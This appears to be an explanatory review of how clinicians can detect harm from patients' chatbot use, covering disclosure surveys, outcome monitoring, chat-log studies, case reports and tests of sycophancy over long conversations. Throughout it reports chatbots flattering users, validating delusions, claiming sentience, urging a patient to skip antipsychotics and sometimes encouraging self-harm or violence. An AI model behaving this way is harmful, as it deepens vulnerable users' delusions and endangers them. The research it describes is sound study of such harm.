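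There is little evidence that these measures protect patients. Sorting alerts by severity and tailoring them to the patient's own data were among the most common strategies in O'Sullivan's review, but few of its studies tracked patients' health. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, note that most research on AI-based alerts comes from single-site studies. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, describes even the original warnings' impact on patients as unproven. Hospitals can clearly cut the number of alerts, but Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific could also lead to dangerous misses, the same trade-off as in the table above.

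### What silence tells a therapist

Hospital research has focused much more on how clinicians respond to alerts than on the problems that never trigger one. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported a false-negative rate, the share of real problems that an alert system misses.

An alert needs an event to trigger it. If a patient's kidneys slowly weaken while she keeps taking the same tablets, software that checks only new orders will not warn anyone, because there is no new order to check. Similarly, a crisis detector responds only to a message that scores above its threshold, and someone who becomes slightly more withdrawn and reliant on the chatbot each week may never write one.

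In the example of 1,000 patients, about 966 have no alert during the week at the original threshold, and on average only 0.5 of them are in immediate danger. After a week without an alert, a patient's risk of immediate danger drops from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900, so her therapist has good reason to feel reassured on that point.

Now suppose that the chatbot is also gradually turning 100 of the 1,000 patients against someone close to them, and that these patients are no more likely than the others to write anything suicidal. The detector flags them at the same rate as everyone else, so the share being turned against someone is still 10% among patients with no alert. The therapist learns nothing about this harm from a week without alerts, but she may feel reassured anyway, as the breast-screening readers seem to have been.

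Software could look for a trend by comparing a patient's recent conversations with earlier ones. Lowering a crisis detector's threshold would not do this. Lena's therapist would get more alerts about her bad nights but still none about her sister.

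## Surveys and therapy studies: what clinicians learn about their own patients

A therapist whose patient uses a general-purpose chatbot has no alert system. She relies on the patient to tell her about the chatbot, though she may notice the patient getting worse even if nobody mentions the cause.

### How often chatbots come up in therapy

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association ran the largest survey of what therapists hear from patients about AI (*Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*). It invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3%. More than three-quarters said their patients were discussing AI in therapy; 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional, and 13%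 had patients in intimate relationships with a chatbot.

The 77% figure has changed meaning as others repeated it. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* gives it as 77% of psychologists whose patients are using AI. Wallace, in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, writes that 77% "discussed AI use with patients", which could mean that the psychologists raised it. The association's own wording doesn't make clear who raised it.

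It also counts psychologists, not patients. Suppose a psychologist sees 30 patients, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning a chatbot. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^30 = 79%

So the figure could be 77% even if 19 in 20 patients never mentioned it. The low completion rate makes the figure less certain still, because psychologists who had already encountered the issue were probably more likely to answer.

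The same caution applies to the harms. Of the psychologists, 97% thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but 36% said patients were developing some dependency on one and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The gap may mean that serious harm is uncommon, but a psychologist who had overlooked a patient's dependency would have given the same answer as one whose patients had none.

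### How many patients tell their clinician

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support depend on who is surveyed. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite a US survey in which 24% of adults had used a language model for this purpose and a Dutch one in which 38% of adults with a past or present mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. A widely quoted figure of nearly half (48.7%), from Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, covers only people who report mental health problems and already use AI.

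Bernaerts and colleagues' survey in Belgium provides the most relevant numbers on disclosure to a therapist. They used social media, newspapers and lectures to recruit people who used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 111 in psychological treatment at the time, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist about these conversations. Among people whose treatment had ended, the figure was 88%, but many of them may have started using a chatbot only afterwards. The sample was self-selected, so the true share among therapy patients could be much higher or lower.

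Young people in the United States also tend not to tell others when they ask chatbots for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. Just 16% of users had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot for advice, but no more likely to have told anyone (odds ratio 1.01). The confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.35, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

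Such surveys can easily mislead. *Generative AI use before medical visits* reports a higher figure from Poland, where 82.5% of respondents who had used AI before a medical visit answered "No" when asked whether they had informed a physician. But the survey did not establish whether they went on to see one, and the paper warns against reading the result as a rate of non-disclosure. Of all respondents, 72% thought physicians should ask about AI use.

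That last result matters for what a clinic should do, because a patient who hasn't mentioned a chatbot may be hiding it or may never have had a reason to bring it up. Asking would solve the problem if the patient had no reason to mention it, but might not if the patient is hiding it. None of these surveys distinguishes between the two.

Clinicians may also have fewer appointments at which to ask. In Ueda (2026), 28% of 511 people who had ever seen a mental health professional said their visits had become less frequent since they began using AI for the same purpose. The survey can't show that AI use was the reason.

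### The proposal to ask everyone

Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, a short article in JAMA Psychiatry, recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients how they use AI. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) explains that they want clinicians to ask about it as they already ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol. Saba suggests first saying that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, and then asking whether the patient has tried it. The clinician then asks what was helpful and what was unhelpful or problematic, and offers to discuss the risks, including those to privacy.

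Saba stresses that clinicians should be curious, not judgmental, because patients who feel judged will stop talking. He would also encourage patients to bring their chatbot conversations into the session. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association gives the example of a patient who discusses marital trouble with a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with their spouse. A therapist who knows this can help the patient prepare for that conversation.

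The article argues that clinicians "already have the skills these conversations require", in a passage reproduced in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). An exercise at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, gives some reason to doubt this. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous says his team sent a vignette to more than 100 mental health clinicians and asked how they would respond. In the vignette, a man in treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety has stopped going to a support group that had helped him. He says he spends several hours every night with a chatbot, which understands him "better than anyone".

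Most began with curiosity, as Saba and Weeks would want, but many didn't ask basic questions about how much and in what pattern the man used the chatbot. Torous gives no counts and doesn't describe how his team judged the replies, so we can't know from the exercise how common the omission was. He also runs training that addresses the gap he reports. Still, the test was easy in one respect, because the man had already mentioned the chatbot, the hours and the abandoned group. A therapist whose patient says only "I use ChatGPT sometimes" would have to ask for those details.

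The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) found that 80% of more than 2,000 psychiatrists were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

Torous and a group of clinicians he convened propose asking patients which chatbot they use, how much and when they use it, what topics they return to, what they get from it, and whether it has replaced something that helped. Wallace, a behavioural scientist who advises companies on AI in mental health, would also ask whether the conversations have become longer, more frequent or harder to stop, whether the patient relies more on the chatbot's interpretations than before, and whether the patient's beliefs have changed along with the use. In his invented example, which resembles Lena's quarrel, a woman pastes her partner's messages into a chatbot until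 its guesses add up to a case that he is having an affair, though no single reply looks alarming.

These questions work better for gradual sycophancy than asking to see the latest transcript. Lena may not think the chatbot has done anything wrong, but she can probably say whether she was planning a month ago to cut her sister off. Her therapist can then ask what changed her mind. Wallace also advises clinicians to read only as much of a transcript as the clinical question requires, because transcripts contain private information about the patient and other people. A therapist could follow this advice and still look for change over time by asking Lena for two conversations about her sister, one from the start of the month and one from the end.

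No trial has tested whether routinely asking patients about chatbot use leads them to disclose more or helps clinicians find more harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes the combination of high use and low disclosure as well documented, but treats the effects of non-disclosure on diagnosis and treatment as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

### What patients leave out

The clearest evidence on why patients turn to a chatbot instead of a person comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, 71% of whom were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, while 53% feared judgment or misunderstanding and only 31% cited cost.

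Two of the other reasons directly affect what a therapist hears. Of the participants, 28% hadn't thought their concern serious enough for professional help, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and a sympathetic tone alone wouldn't remove that fear.

In interviews for *A Conditional Companion* (2026), some patients describe telling a chatbot things they had kept from a therapist. One had actively withheld information in early sessions but felt freer with ChatGPT, and another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with ChatGPT than with a therapist or family doctor.

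Patients kept secrets from therapists before chatbots existed. In *Beneath the Surface of Long-Term Therapy* (1993), Hill, Thompson and colleagues studied 26 pairs of clients and therapists and found that 65% of the clients had left something unsaid in the session, usually something negative. Therapists guessed what it was only 27% of the time. In *Lying in Psychotherapy* (2016), Blanchard and Farber surveyed 547 clients, counting omissions and understatements as lies, and 93% recalled having lied to their therapist. The most common lie was minimising how bad they felt (54%), and 31% had concealed or disguised thoughts of suicide.

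Blanchard and Farber later asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Most wanted to avoid practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. They wanted therapists to explain plainly what would and wouldn't lead to hospital. Lena's therapist should probably explain this before asking what she types to her chatbot after midnight.

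The same fear could undermine supervision that relies on alerts. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank possible chatbot replies to a message about suicide. On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources or a handoff to a human 1.30 positions above continued conversation. The gap was 0.54 among people with any such thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The patients who most need an alert to reach their therapist may be the most willing to switch to a chatbot that won't send one. But the message was hypothetical, so the rankings don't show what anyone would do in a crisis.

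Patients who are entirely open can also give misleading answers, because they judge the chatbot by how it makes them feel. In the same survey, 75% said their interactions were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3% said they were harmful, destabilising or worsening that often. But when asked about particular behaviours, 54% said they had seen a chatbot normalise or encourage a harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an ungrounded belief. Of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 reported at least one of these.

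The scales explain part of this gap, since someone who received such a reply once would count towards the 54% but not the 3%. Participants also interpreted the replies from memory, and nobody checked the logs. The comparison still suggests that "Has it been helpful?" is a poor screening question. "Has it ever suggested that you keep something from other people?" gives Lena something specific to remember. Neither question would uncover the wrong advice about her antidepressant, so her therapist would also have to ask what the chatbot has said about her medication.

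### Noticing that a patient is getting worse

A therapist who hears nothing about a patient's chatbot might still notice its effects, because she sees the patient regularly and knows how the patient was months earlier. Research on how well therapists detect deterioration is therefore relevant, even though it predates chatbots.

The best-known test is *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure* by Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005). Over three weeks, therapists at a university counselling centre, both trainees and licensed professionals, recorded after each session whether they expected the client to finish treatment worse off than at the start. They knew the purpose of the study, and the researchers had told them that about 8% of clients typically deteriorate. Of 550 clients, 40 did, according to the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a form on which clients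 rate their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning. The therapists had predicted deterioration in three clients and were right about one of them. Their sensitivity was

1 / 40 = 2.5%

A statistical rule that compared each client's scores with the usual course of recovery picked out 36 of the 40, though with many more false alarms.

The result is striking, but the therapists had to predict an outcome, which is harder than noticing that someone is worse today. Optimistic predictions were also likely to be right. A therapist who predicted that nobody would deteriorate would have been right about 510 of the 550 clients, one more than the real therapists were. Therapists may also know that a client is doing badly but not predict failure because they expect to help the client improve.

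Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing recognition in *Do We Know When Our Clients Get Worse?* They took clients whose questionnaire scores had deteriorated and checked the progress notes for any sign that the therapist had noticed. They found such a sign in 21% of cases, and in 32% when the decline was very large. A therapist can notice a decline without writing it down, and a score can worsen for a week without the client being in lasting trouble. But neither possibility easily explains why about two-thirds of the very large declines went unmentioned.

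Like the radiologists who missed rare cancers, these therapists were looking for something uncommon, and they also had a personal stake in not finding it. Walfish and colleagues (2012) asked 129 mental health professionals to compare themselves with their peers. On average, the professionals placed themselves at the 80th percentile, and none rated themselves below average.

### Trials of routine outcome monitoring

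A questionnaire can reveal decline that therapists overlook. In routine outcome monitoring, the patient fills in a short symptom form before each session, and software compares the score with the expected course for people who started at a similar level. When a patient is doing much worse than expected, the software warns the therapist that the case is "not on track". Some systems also suggest what to examine next, such as the patient's motivation or the relationship with the therapist.

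Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010) combined six early trials and found that among patients who went off track, about 20% deteriorated under usual care, compared with about 9% when therapists received the warnings. Lambert, who also worked on Hannan's study, helped develop the questionnaire these trials used.

Broader reviews found much smaller benefits. *Routine Use of Patient Reported Outcome Measures*, a Cochrane review by Kendrick and colleagues (2016), pooled symptom results from 12 studies with 3,696 participants. The standardised difference was 0.07 in favour of feedback, but the confidence interval included zero, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. An unplanned analysis found a somewhat larger benefit, 0.22, for patients who were not on track. *Using Progress Feedback to Improve Outcomes*, by de Jong and colleagues (2021), pooled 58 studies with more than 21,000 patients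 and found an effect of 0.15. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average patient whose therapist got feedback ended up better than about 56% of those whose therapist didn't. Some trials found no effect, including a Dutch one in emergency psychiatry by van Oenen and colleagues (2016).

The rule in Hannan's study found 36 of 40 deteriorating clients, but the average gain from feedback in trials is small. Finding a decline helps only if the therapist believes the warning, works out the cause and has something better to offer. Many patients in these trials were also doing well, so feedback could do little to improve their outcomes.

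These studies undermine the assumption that regular contact with a patient is enough to reveal a gradual decline. None of them involved a chatbot, so they don't show how often therapists overlook harm from one. In one respect, the therapists in Hannan's study had an easier job than Lena's therapist, because their clients' problems were the subject of every session. Lena's conversations with the chatbot take place outside her sessions, and if her therapist does see her getting worse, nothing points to the chatbot as a cause.

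A questionnaire would help with some harms more than others. Monitoring would have shown Ms A making good progress while her chatbot habit was forming. The later rise in her anxiety score should have triggered a warning, which would have given her therapist good reason to ask what had changed between sessions, including her use of the chatbot. Lena might never trigger a warning, because cutting off her sister could come as a relief and might even improve her scores for a while.

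## Chat logs and case reports: harms that build up over weeks

Lena's therapist could see from a worsening questionnaire score that something is wrong, but she would need to read the conversations to see whether the chatbot contributed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed such conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot.

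The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers found participants through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. They excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and one died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

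Everyone in the study had come to harm, so it can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and their logs may be just as full of flattery. If so, a therapist who found flattery in a patient's logs would learn little about that patient.

### How the researchers coded the messages

Members of the team read the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about harm.

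To check the model, three researchers labelled each of 560 messages without seeing its answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The model's kappa with the human majority was 0.566, and the humans' kappa with one another was 0.613. The model therefore did almost as well as another person would have, but the researchers often disagreed with one another.

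The model also tended to find too many matches. Of 280 randomly selected messages, it marked 49 as matches, while the human majority marked only 25. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high overall, although they are much more reliable for some codes than for others.

### How much there is to read

The average log contains

391,562 / 19 ≈ 20,600 messages

A therapist would need about 57 hours to read it at ten seconds a message, and many messages would take longer because chatbots often write several paragraphs at a time.

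Log lengths vary widely around the average. The shortest log has 125 messages, which would take about 20 minutes to read, and the longest has 121,415, which would take 337 hours. The median is 12,062 messages, or about 34 hours. Some participants submitted only one conversation, so their full histories may be much longer.

A therapist who kept up from the beginning would have less to read at a time. The user with the median log exchanged about 210 messages per fortnight, averaged over more than two years, or 35 minutes of reading before each appointment. The user with the longest log averaged about 2,900 messages per fortnight, or eight hours of reading. Both users' activity likely varied, so the fortnights that mattered most probably had the most to read.

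A therapist who opened five conversations at random to save time would mostly get short ones. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, although the mean is 82 and the longest has 5,067. Declarations of love and claims that the chatbot is sentient were much more common in the long ones. Opening only the latest conversations would usually miss the longest one, which came in the first half of the user's history in 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation.

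### What an excerpt, a conversation and a full history reveal

How much of a log a therapist has to read depends on what she is looking for.

| Pattern | How common in the 19 logs | Least she must read to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot flatters or agrees | More than 80% of chatbot messages | An excerpt, though it may pass for ordinary support |
| The chatbot claims feelings or sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | An excerpt |
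| The user writes about suicide or self-harm | 69 messages | The excerpt that contains it |
| Declarations of affection come with long conversations | All 19 users expressed affection | A whole conversation |
| Crises recur although the chatbot offers crisis lines | Many users | Several conversations |
| Practical use turns into a relationship or a private theory | Several users | Most of the history |

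The figure for sycophancy is slightly uncertain, because Moore and colleagues give more than 80% in their introduction and more than 70% in a chart that counts every user equally. At either rate, almost any excerpt would contain some sycophancy. But the codes for sycophancy include encouraging the user and summarising what the user has said, and good therapists do both, so a therapist who read ten such replies might think the chatbot was listening well.

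Other flattery is harder to mistake for support. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The model marked 37.5% of chatbot messages as attaching grand significance to the user or the conversation. This figure is shaky, because when humans checked 13 of the messages marked this way, the majority agreed with the model on only 4.

The code for claims of sentience was much more reliable, with human agreement on 13 of 14 marked messages. If these claims were spread evenly through the logs, ten randomly chosen chatbot replies would include at least one with probability

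1 − 0.788^10 = 91%

In reality they cluster in certain conversations, so the chance is lower. But a therapist who saw a chatbot say it loved her patient would know to ask about it without reading the rest of the history.

Messages about suicide are also easy to recognize when read, but they are rare. The 69 messages amount to one in every 5,700, or one for every 16 hours of reading, and only three users wrote five or more. Software is better suited to this search than a therapist. The model marked 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 69. They didn't read the unmarked messages in the same way, so they don't know how many the model missed.

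After messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. The model classified the chatbot's response as encouraging or enabling self-harm in 9.9% of cases. The researchers confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged violence after 16.7% of these and encouraged it after 33.3%, though the paper gives the encouragement figure as 17% in one sentence.

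The figures for encouragement need particular caution. The researchers agreed with the model on three of the ten messages they checked that it had marked as enabling self-harm, and on three of ten for violence. Some of the real examples are still appalling. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

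A single conversation can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. A therapist who read one conversation in which the chatbot gave a crisis line number would probably think it had responded correctly. Moore and colleagues found that many users went through repeated crises while messaging, which suggests that a phone number may not be enough for everyone. The therapist would have to read several such conversations with the same patient to notice that the advice had not helped.

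### Affection and long conversations

The researchers tested whether particular kinds of message went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of the conversation already over)

Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot as after other messages at the same relative point in the conversation (exp(β₁) > 2). After messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience, they continued more than 1.5 times as long (exp(β₁) > 1.5). When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

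This is consistent with affection keeping people talking, but people may also grow affectionate because they have talked for so long. The equation also doesn't adjust for differences between users. If a few people were both romantic and inclined to very long conversations, the ratio would rise even if affection never prolonged a conversation.

A therapist could see the affection in one conversation. She could tell from message counts and timestamps, without reading the messages, whether her patient was spending more time with the chatbot each week.

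### Why the slowest changes are the hardest to count

The most gradual changes appear in the summaries that the researchers wrote after reading the logs. One user was writing a screenplay with the chatbot and became attached to a recurring character. The user had the chatbot play that character, and it wrote love letters. The user then developed romantic feelings for the chatbot. An excerpt from the early weeks would have shown a writer at work, and one from the end would have shown an alarming attachment but not how it developed.

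*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in interviews with nine affected users, many of whom also appear in the log study. Participants often say that they began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory. Some then contacted outsiders about their ideas or pursued patents, while losing sleep and money. A patient at the start of such a drift could truthfully tell a therapist that she used AI only for work, so the therapist would have to ask again some weeks later.

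Moore's team did not measure how quickly any of this developed. They gave their model four messages at a time, much like a therapist reading one excerpt, so the percentages show how often something happened across a whole log but not whether it became more frequent. The logs contain good examples of gradual sycophancy, but the study gives no rate for it. Of the messages whose model is known, 81% came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since had several successors. Researchers have begun to replay conversations from logs like these to newer chatbots, which tests more directly whether the problem grows with use.

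Counting objectionable messages may miss some harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article, describes people who use chatbots compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from others although nothing overtly unsafe appears in the conversation. For these patients, how they live may be better evidence of harm than what the chatbot writes.

### What users and families reported

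*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger but less detailed set of cases. It analyses 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others close to a user. Some of these cases may also appear in Moore's study, since both teams worked with the same support group.

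Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions. In 50 of those 102 (49%), the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 3 of the 185 reports mentioned a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs. The raters had short accounts written after the event and no transcripts, and their agreement on whether a delusion was present was moderate (kappa 0.52). People who felt misled by a chatbot were also more likely to write in.

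The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, but only 64 reports included it. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration. A patient who sees a therapist every two weeks would have about nine appointments in four months. But most of these people may not have had a therapist. Only 55 reports mentioned a health professional, and 39 mentioned a hospital admission. The analysis doesn't show whether any of those professionals knew about the chatbot.

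Relatives and friends described more severe changes than users did. They mentioned isolation in 84% of their reports and loss of insight in 60%, compared with 31% and 22% for users writing about themselves. The two groups were describing different people, and families may have written mainly about the worst cases. Their form also asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. Still, someone in the middle of a delusion has trouble reporting it. With Lena's permission, her therapist could learn a lot from one call to a friend.

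In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues warn that the cluster may only reflect growing use. But the timing suggests a weakness in occasional review, because a therapist who had read a patient's conversations in March and found them harmless might not have expected the same chatbot to behave differently in May.

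### What clinicians wrote in their notes

Danish researchers searched one region's psychiatric records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The search covered all the notes on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The words appeared in notes on 126 patients, or about 1 in 430. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive.

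These figures can't show how many patients came to harm, because clinicians weren't asking about chatbots systematically and were presumably more likely to write about use that worried them. The 1 in 430 figure better measures how rarely chatbots came up in patients' records, although the search period began before ChatGPT existed and the early months could contain few mentions. The number of entries describing possible harm rose over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In the same article, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, urges professionals to discuss chatbots with patients and says chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

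### When and how clinicians found out

Individual case reports show more about how clinicians learn of a problem. They are a poor guide to how often supervision succeeds, because a therapist who prevents a crisis with a good question has no dramatic case to publish. Some clinicians also meet the patient only after the harm has occurred. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a forensic psychiatrist says that she evaluated about 30 people in a year for violent felony charges, and that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of 2 of them before the crime.

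*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in a specialist programme for first episodes of psychosis who had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His parents had noticed that he was becoming secretive. A peer-support worker who gained his trust learned that he spent hours every day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He had not been taking the antipsychotic as prescribed during the six weeks in which his doctors were judging its effect.

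The team switched him to long-acting injections. He and the team also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit his use to brief supervised tasks. His delusions eased over about three months, but because several things changed at once, it's unclear which of them helped. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a "scenario" and a "vignette", so it may not describe one real patient. It is still a useful example of a harmful pattern coming to light through a trusting relationship, without anyone reading a transcript.

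In another case, clinicians learned about the chatbot quickly but could not prevent a relapse. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional taking medication for depression, anxiety and ADHD. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

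Her clinicians read the logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped form the delusion. A reader who saw only the warning would have thought the chatbot was behaving responsibly. But a fortnightly review could not have caught the conversation in time, because the crisis developed over a couple of sleepless nights.

After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and asked it for therapy. Three months later, again short of sleep, she returned to hospital with the same belief about her brother. Pierre and colleagues don't say whether her psychiatrist knew about Alfred. They report that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so closer supervision of the chatbot might not have prevented it.

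A chatbot can also contradict clinicians while they are treating the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, citing advice from ChatGPT. He later gave his doctors a transcript in which the chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic and told him that others could mistake his spiritual awakening for mania. The chatbot also gave him sensible advice to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

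The hospital added "no ChatGPT" to his care plan, and he recovered over the following weeks, though he had a hypomanic spell during that time. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. They also point out that he may have had other conversations with the chatbot that they never saw.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and strange behaviour. When they took away her phone, they found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had a history of anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. Anyone supervising her care could have read the messages during the three months before the week she became visibly ill.

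Even when a patient mentions a chatbot, clinicians may not ask what it has been telling him. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not the content of the conversations. This happened with a Danish man in his twenties who developed mania during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, while he was seeing a psychologist from time to time. He first asked ChatGPT for help with his master's thesis, and later uploaded about 200 pages of his diary for a psychological assessment. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market.

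In the emergency department, he said that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked more about it. He continued the conversations on the ward, where the chatbot kept confirming his beliefs. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the whole log only after that. It showed how grandiose his beliefs had been and led to a final diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms. The patient said he had still been psychotic when he left hospital, but had known what to say to get discharged.

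## Tests of chatbots: how sycophancy grows over long use

In the log that the Danish psychiatrist eventually read, a chatbot confirmed a patient's beliefs for weeks. The log couldn't show whether the chatbot had become more agreeable or had been equally agreeable throughout while the man's ideas grew. A therapist who compared early replies with late ones would see the chatbot change in the first case, but in the second she would find the same warm tone throughout and would have to look at what it was agreeing with. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping a user's messages fixed while they change the model, the length of the conversation or what the chatbot remembers.

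### Where the agreement comes from

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, this training should make a chatbot more likely to agree with its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed that people rate such replies higher, but they didn't test the effect of training a model on those ratings. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might contribute to delusions, calls the link between this training and sycophancy a hypothesis, while Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, present it as fact.

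Training could explain why a chatbot flatters Lena on the first night, and why its behaviour changes when the company updates it. It doesn't explain why the flattery grows between updates, when the underlying model normally stays the same.

The text the model works from does change. To write a reply, the model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the tenth night, a single long conversation about her sister would consist mostly of Lena's account and the chatbot's agreement with it, and another agreeing reply would fit that text well. Many chatbots also have conversation memory, which lets them draw on earlier messages or stored facts about the user. Memory could carry Lena's view of her sister into a conversation that looks like a fresh start.

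### What a chatbot remembers about its user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked the study's chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

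Each model answered without context, then with a student's full conversation history, and then with a short memory profile that software extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
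| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

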